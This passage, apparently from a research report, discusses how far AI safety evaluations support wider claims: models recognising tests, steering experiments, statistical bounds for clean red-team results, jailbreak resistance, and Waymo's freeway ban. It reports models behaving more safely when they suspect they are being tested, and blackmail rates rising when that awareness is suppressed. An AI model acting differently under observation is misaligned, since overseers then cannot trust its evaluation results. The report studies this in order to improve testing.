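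Anthropic checked whether models voiced suspicion of being tested, and revised its scenarios accordingly. It expects unvoiced awareness to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. This is a new kind of selection leakage, because repeated revision could favour scenarios that models recognise as tests without saying so. A separate measure of awareness, not used in the revisions, would help to detect this.

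The realism win rate is how often a judge, shown one real and one simulated transcript, picks the simulated one as more realistic. A rate of 50% suggests that the judge cannot tell them apart. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. OpenAI raised it from 11.6% to 49.5% for its coding agents, partly by giving the tool simulator a copy of the codebase from the right date.

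However, *Measuring eval awareness* shows that judges tend to prefer whichever transcript comes second. Showing the pairs in random order, as OpenAI did, doesn't remove the problem, because a judge that always picked the second transcript would produce a win rate of 50% even if every simulation were obviously fake. OpenAI's judge picked out the real transcript 88.4% of the time against the simplest simulator, so it was not choosing by order alone. Publishing the win rate separately for each order would make the 49.5% win rate easier to trust.

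### Runs with and without voiced suspicion

Testers can also compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. Apollo Research tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that it unambiguously referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some scenarios, the Sonnet model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

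The simplest correction is to discard runs in which the model says it suspects a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this when comparing models' reasoning on hints from the user and hints from a tool. The filter removed 2.7% of runs with user hints and 0.9% of runs with tool hints, and no model's advantage for user hints shrank by more than 0.002. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the advantage, though the paper notes possible judge errors and selection effects.

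As Anthropic points out, discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion fully corrects the failure rate only if the model always voices its suspicion. If a model voices suspicion in 20 of 100 runs and fails in none of them, but fails in four of the other 80, discarding the 20 raises the failure rate from 4% to 5%. If the model also silently recognised the test in 40 of the remaining 80 runs and behaved well in all 40, its failure rate when it suspected nothing was four in 40, or 10%.

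The comparison can also exaggerate the effect. Models are more likely to voice suspicion in crude scenarios, where the right answer may be obvious anyway. Comparing repeated runs of the same scenario avoids this problem by holding crudeness constant. Even then, something else in a run might have made the model both suspicious and cautious.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, its ability to recognise tests does not make the results misleading. Defenders of current evaluations can point to several findings. Anthropic says that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it thinks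 its answers are being observed and when it thinks they are not. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and others, which found that voiced awareness has limited effect on behaviour.

More realistic tests support the same conclusion. Making Petri's scenarios more realistic left most rates of misbehaviour about the same, and giving the auditor real code and tools did not significantly change how often models hacked their rewards. These results offer limited reassurance, because models may still have recognised many of the improved scenarios as tests. A judge preferred the real transcript in about two-thirds of the reward-hacking pairs.

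The strongest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers weaken a model's internal representation of being in a test and run the test again. For Opus 4.5, this did not change the rates of research sabotage or of framing someone for a crime, and it raised the rate of blackmail only slightly. In broader audits it increased misbehaviour modestly, but weakening random features also increased misbehaviour, though by less, so some of the increase came from disturbing the model in any way.

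Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, which raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, as described earlier. Even in the worst case, the steered model misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 did without steering. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on these tests. Steering can leave some awareness in place, so the true effect of awareness could be larger than measured.

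There is also direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's safety behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link voiced awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and experiments in which steering changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Awareness can also make a model behave worse, since it may misbehave if it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

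Recognising a test therefore doesn't always distort the result, and for recent Claude models the average distortion seems modest. But a small average effect does little to support a claim that a model never commits blackmail, as the rise in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from zero shows. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from tests of 37 open models that the size of the effect also differs between models and scenarios, so a developer cannot assume that a reassuring result from an earlier model applies to a new one.

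A reader of the Mythos 5.2 card who learns that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts still doesn't know whether it made the model safer or less safe, or by how much. That is why cheema's criticism of the card matters. A developer could measure the effect by running each scenario in matched versions that differ only in the cues that it is a test, with and without steering, and publishing the failure rate for each condition.

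## From the conditions tested to a wider safety claim

A test can stay secret and look realistic and still be too narrow. The sixth premise of a held-out shift test is that the conditions tested are numerous and varied enough to support the wider claim. Suppose a language model safely handles every harmful request in a test that uses ROT13 and a few other disguises. A developer might draw conclusions from this about

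- more requests in the same disguises;
- requests in other disguises that the same writers could have chosen;
- requests in disguises that those writers would never have thought of.

Testers can use sampling theory to put an upper bound on the failure rate for new requests that use the same disguises as the test. If they chose those disguises at random from a larger set, they can also bound the failure rate across that set. They can't use it to bound the failure rate for disguises that the test's writers didn't think of.

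### More items in the same condition

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all ROT13 requests. If the n requests in a test are independent, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The result is close to 3/n, where n is the number of requests tested. A test of 100 requests with no failures gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure rate, and one of 299 requests with no failures gives a bound of 1%.

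Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also asks how far a clean test should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model fails at some rate p and that it fails at half that rate. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

138 clean prompts double the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. The next table gives the number of clean prompts needed to meet this standard and three stricter ones.

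| What the clean test achieves | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of the halved rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rules out the full rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiplies the odds of the halved rate by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiplies them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 prompts about 5% of the time, so passing them all is taken to rule out that rate. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass them all 22% of the time. Passing all 299 therefore multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by only 4.5.

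The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might start with even odds that the model is safe and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, that regulator needs the evidence in the last row.

A test with one failure can still support a claim of a lower failure rate. In a test of 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. One failure therefore still favours the halved rate of 0.5% over 1% and multiplies its odds by 6.8, compared with 13.7 for a test with no failures. But if the developer has claimed that the model never does something, one confirmed failure refutes the claim.

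Comparing the failure rates of two models takes far more prompts than showing that one model's rate is below a given limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the chance is 22.6%. A company may therefore have good evidence that its new model fails less than 1% of the time but almost no evidence that it is safer than the old one.

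### When the harm is rare

The number of prompts needed to test for a failure is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so tests of ordinary size can't establish much about rare harms. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass all of them 81% of the time.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. Even if a test of that size finds no failures, it can't double the odds that the failure rate has halved when the original rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. That rate is still high for a popular product. If users sent 10 million relevant requests each week, a model with that rate would fail about 140 times.

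A skilled search can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team would find a dangerous weakness in 90% of unacceptably risky models and would obtain a harmful output from 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing in a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). For a harm that occurs in one prompt in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to raise the odds as much.

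These percentages are invented. To get real ones, a red team would have to search both models known to have the weakness and models known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build models with a known weakness but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models matters just as much. If the red team got a harmful output from 85% of those, an unsuccessful search would raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5.

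A search in which an expert tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, also counts as one trial, not 100. A second trial requires another person to start again without knowing what the expert tried.

### Counting families instead of prompts

Each of the protocol's twelve scenario families used its own disguise, so the strength of a claim about disguises in general depends on how many families the evaluator tested.

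The formula for prompts also works for families. If a share q of all possible families would make the model fail, the model passes all m independently drawn families with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. After m passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

| Families tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share of families that would fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 17 | 16% |
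| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The protocol sealed only three families of disguises. A failure on any one of them would be important, but a model that passed all three could still fail on most other disguises.

Suppose a developer reports 5,000 prompts with no failures. If they were independent draws from everything the claim covers, the failure rate would be at most 0.06%. If they come from only seven families, that limit applies only to new prompts from those families. Up to 35% of other families could still make the model fail, and writing another 5,000 prompts for the same seven would not reduce that figure.

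A test plan also has to define when a model fails a family of requests. A reasonable rule is that it fails if it mishandles more than 1% of them. If the model handles about 300 requests from a family without a mistake, testers can rule out failure with 95% confidence, so they should use any remaining budget to test new families.

The bound assumes that the tester drew the families at random, which rarely happens. Researchers chose the 17 scenario classes of Fail2Drive and the seven failure types of MOOD, so perfect scores would not justify bounds of 16% and 35%, respectively. A perfect score could be stronger evidence than the formula suggests if researchers choose unusually hard families, or much weaker evidence if they choose whatever comes to mind most easily.

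An evaluator can make the assumption true by listing the candidates before drawing any. For example, four teams might list 60 disguises, and the evaluator might draw 17 at random and write requests for those. If the model passes all 17, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it would fail at most eight of the 60. This conclusion applies only to the listed disguises, but the list can be long because writing a short description of a disguise takes much less work than writing and checking 150 requests.

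### How much correlated prompts are worth

Counting each family once is cautious, because prompts within a family are not perfect copies of each other. A version of the formula used earlier for OpenAI's 53 evaluations covers the cases in between. If a test has n prompts with k in each family, it carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same family. It is 0 if one result is no guide to the other and 1 if the model always passes or fails a whole family together. The table compares a large test of few families with a small test of many.

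| Correlation ρ | 5,000 prompts in 7 families | 1,000 prompts in 50 families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 615 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 95 |
| 1 | 7 | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the smaller test more informative. Adding prompts to the same families soon helps very little, because the effective size can never exceed the number of families divided by the correlation ρ. With seven families and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 70, so doubling the test to 10,000 prompts raises its effective size only from 69.1 to 69.6.

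Kaur warns against putting this effective size into the formula for a clean test, because it is an approximation based on variance. Using 69 as n would give an upper bound of 4.2% on the average failure rate. For the same seven families and the same correlation, a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound rises to about 6%. All three bounds are far above the 0.06% for independent prompts.

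If the model passes every prompt, the results don't vary, so the tester can't use them to estimate the correlation ρ. The tester has to take a value from tests that other models partly failed, or use the number of families instead, which requires no estimate. Results from one family may be a poor guide to results from another, as the weak correlations among OpenAI's alignment evaluations suggest.

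Several answers to one prompt form a cluster too. Kaur reports that Anthropic gave Claude 2 328 held-out prompts and sampled five answers to each. For four prompts, an estimated 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), at least one answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per answer matters as well, because users receive individual answers, but the published account does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the five answers to a prompt were clearly not independent.

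### Scoring whole safety facts

A benchmark can use the right unit for its score. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) turns 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 test scenarios, about 100 per fact. One fact is that melon balls are a choking hazard for small children. In one scenario, a user plans to pack melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. The model should warn the user about choking before it suggests other foods.

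The main score is the share of facts a model passes, not the share of scenarios. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 58% of the facts. Newer models may well do better, but the scoring method remains useful.

Suppose two models each handle 99% of scenarios correctly, and a model passes a fact only if it handles all 100 variants of that fact. If the first model's errors fall at random, it will pass only about 37% of the facts. If the second model's errors all concern one fact in 100, it will pass the other 99%. Both models have the same average over scenarios, but the first is slightly unreliable about everything, while the second has a few specific gaps that its developer could fix.

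Counting facts rather than scenarios also gives a more realistic margin of error. If the 104 facts were a random sample, the 58% would have a margin of about 9.5 points either way. Treating all 10,428 scenarios as independent would shrink the margin to about 0.9 points.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used SAGE-Eval to test a wider kind of transfer. They trained three small models on safety facts from some domains, such as medicine or outdoor activities, and tested them on facts from others. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate fixed example answers. In the new method, the model wrote its own answers, and training moved these towards what the original model would have written if reminded of the relevant fact. Measured by the share of facts that reached various pass rates, the new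 method did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of the three models and equally well for the third.

This is better evidence of transfer than a test on new wordings of familiar facts. It is still limited in breadth, because SAGE-Eval has only seven domains and at most six can be in the test part, however many of the 5,681 test prompts each one supplies. The training also made one model, Llama 3.1 8B, too cautious about a few facts, which lowered its score on a matching set of harmless prompts from 0.89 to 0.81.

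### Why sampling sets no limit outside the sample

The calculations so far apply to a source from which the tester has drawn a sample. Kaur gives a short argument for why they don't extend to other sources. A system might fail only in one condition, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of later use. Such a system would almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly every time it was used. A larger test from the same source doesn't exclude this possibility, so without some assumption that links the test to later use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in later use. The bound based on total variation distance leads to the same conclusion, since it allows any failure rate in a condition that the test leaves out.

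Benchmark prompts can be worded quite differently from ordinary queries. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chats. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. Some difference is expected, because most people do not ask chatbots for harmful things. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to test this.

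### Equal scores, different behaviour

A machine learning problem is underspecified if several systems fit the training data and the usual tests equally well but behave differently elsewhere. CoinRun with the coin always at the far right is a simple example.

Han and colleagues trained language models to resist jailbreaks in two ways, with fixed example refusals and with their new method. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests that had not appeared in training, each already rewritten as a jailbreak. Before training, these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 32% of the time. After training with either method, none succeeded.

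The researchers then trained another language model to attack each defended model, rewarding it for each successful attack. This attacker succeeded on about 12% of the harmful requests when Qwen3-4B was trained on fixed refusals, and on none when it was trained with the new method. Resisting all 100 attacks in a fixed test implies a failure rate of at most 3.0% on attacks of that kind. The 12% is consistent with that limit because the trained attacker produced a different kind of prompt.

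For a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods gave roughly equal protection even against the adaptive attacker, but after training on fixed refusals, the model's accuracy on three tests of ability, including science and mathematics questions, fell below 10%. Two models with equal safety scores can therefore also differ greatly in how much ability they lost in safety training.

The size of the new method's advantage is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the average rate at which training on fixed refusals resists the adaptive attacker, but the results section implies about 95%. The researchers also trained a separate attacker for each defended model, and some attackers may have learned better than others.

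A developer can check for underspecification by training several copies of a system with the same method and data but different random seeds. If the copies score equally in the familiar conditions but very differently in a new one, the familiar scores don't determine performance in the new condition. Agreement between the copies is less informative, since a whole set of CoinRun agents could agree because they had all learned to run to the right.

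### Making the assumptions explicit

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. An intelligence test produces a score on particular questions, but people want to use it to draw conclusions about intelligence. Construct validity concerns the assumptions that connect such a score to the wider conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning and write it as

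M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of further assumptions that make I follow from M(F). For a claim about new items from the same source, these assumptions are fairly modest. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent samples from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this internal validity.

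Wider conclusions also need external and content validity. External validity means that the result holds up when a tester varies the benchmark in relevant ways, for instance by using other disguises. Content validity means that the test represents the task named in the conclusion. A test containing only direct requests for dangerous instructions would not represent "refusing to help with crime", since a model can also help with a crime by giving harmless-looking advice to somebody who has mentioned a plan. If people will use the score to decide whether to deploy a system, it also has to reflect the consequences of that decision, which the driving score did badly because it treated a stalled car much like a crash.

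Their procedure has four steps, and the last is the most useful for a safety report. The developer states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model refuses harmful requests in any disguise, and has tested 17 disguises chosen at random from a list of 60. After the fourth step, the developer would claim only that the model passed all 17 and would probably fail at most eight of the 60. The developer would have to drop the word "any" or support it with another kind of evidence.

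### What can support a claim beyond the sample

One way to support a wider safety claim is to give a causal reason why a new condition should make no difference. For example, a car that brakes according to measured distance should stop for any solid object, whatever it looks like. But a plausible reason can be wrong. TransFuser++ failed at Fail2Drive's picture walls despite its lidar, perhaps because it had not learned to rely on distance there. A tester should therefore treat such a reason as a hypothesis and check it with matched pairs of scenes.

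Knowing the mechanism gives stronger support for a wider claim, particularly when engineers have built a limit into the system. An AI agent with no access to a company's payment system can't make a payment, however strange the request. This holds without testing a sample of requests, provided the access controls work. The rule-based guard for driving models gives a weaker guarantee, because it can apply its stopping-distance rule only to obstacles the car has detected. For behaviour that a network has learned, researchers can look for the internal features that produce it and test them by changing them. Such work can reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue, but so far it rarely covers enough of a large model to rule out other causes of failure.

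Where neither kind of knowledge is available, developers have to rely on monitoring the system in use. Monitoring limits the damage if somebody notices the failure and stops the system quickly, but it does not predict how the system will behave in a new condition. It suits failures that are visible and mild at first, such as a car that enters a closed lane and stops. It is a poor substitute for evidence before release when a failure could be catastrophic the first time or when a model could conceal it.

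### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo's robotaxis have one of the best safety records of any AI system in public use, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways.

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

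Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from older data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early figure may have been due to chance. A tester who saw only the average would not have known how uncertain the result for a particular city was.

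On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) also describes a car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

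Waymo had already suspended freeway driving earlier in the year and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason for the new ban as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

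The crash record and the ban are compatible. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways because, according to Waymo, its cars had not driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The record also counts injuries, so a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone would not affect it, even if the record included freeways.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
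|---|---|---|
| 271.3 million driverless miles | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the same cities | Freeways, heavy snow, and the current software taken alone |
| Entries into closed freeway lanes | The cars can fail to respond to a closure, and the corrections after May did not fully solve this | How often they fail, and how often somebody would be hurt |
| A clean test on closures drawn at random | A limit on the share of similar closures that the cars would enter | Other freeway hazards |
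| Monitoring after a return to freeways | Quick detection of new failures | Whether the first failure will be harmless |

The current software needs its own entry because the record combines many versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's cars and software make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Pooling versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of a technology, but a new version could lose an ability that an old one had. Before releasing a version, Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and other evidence, to decide whether it is safe enough. It doesn't use the crash statistics for that decision.

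California will keep the restrictions until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. For construction zones, testers could recreate closures drawn at random from road authorities' records and keep them from the engineers who wrote the corrections. The test should count closures rather than drives, because the three cars that entered the same closure in November are closer to one failure than to three. Even 10,000 drives without a mistake past seven closures would leave a 95% upper bound of 35% on the failure rate per closure. If the cars handled 59 different closures without a mistake, the bound would be 5%, which is still high for a fleet that could meet several closures every night.

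No one can draw a sample from "other roadway hazards" because there is no complete list of them. For those hazards, the state would have to rely on Waymo's reasons for expecting its cars to handle them, on prompt incident reports, and on its own power to take the cars off the freeway again.
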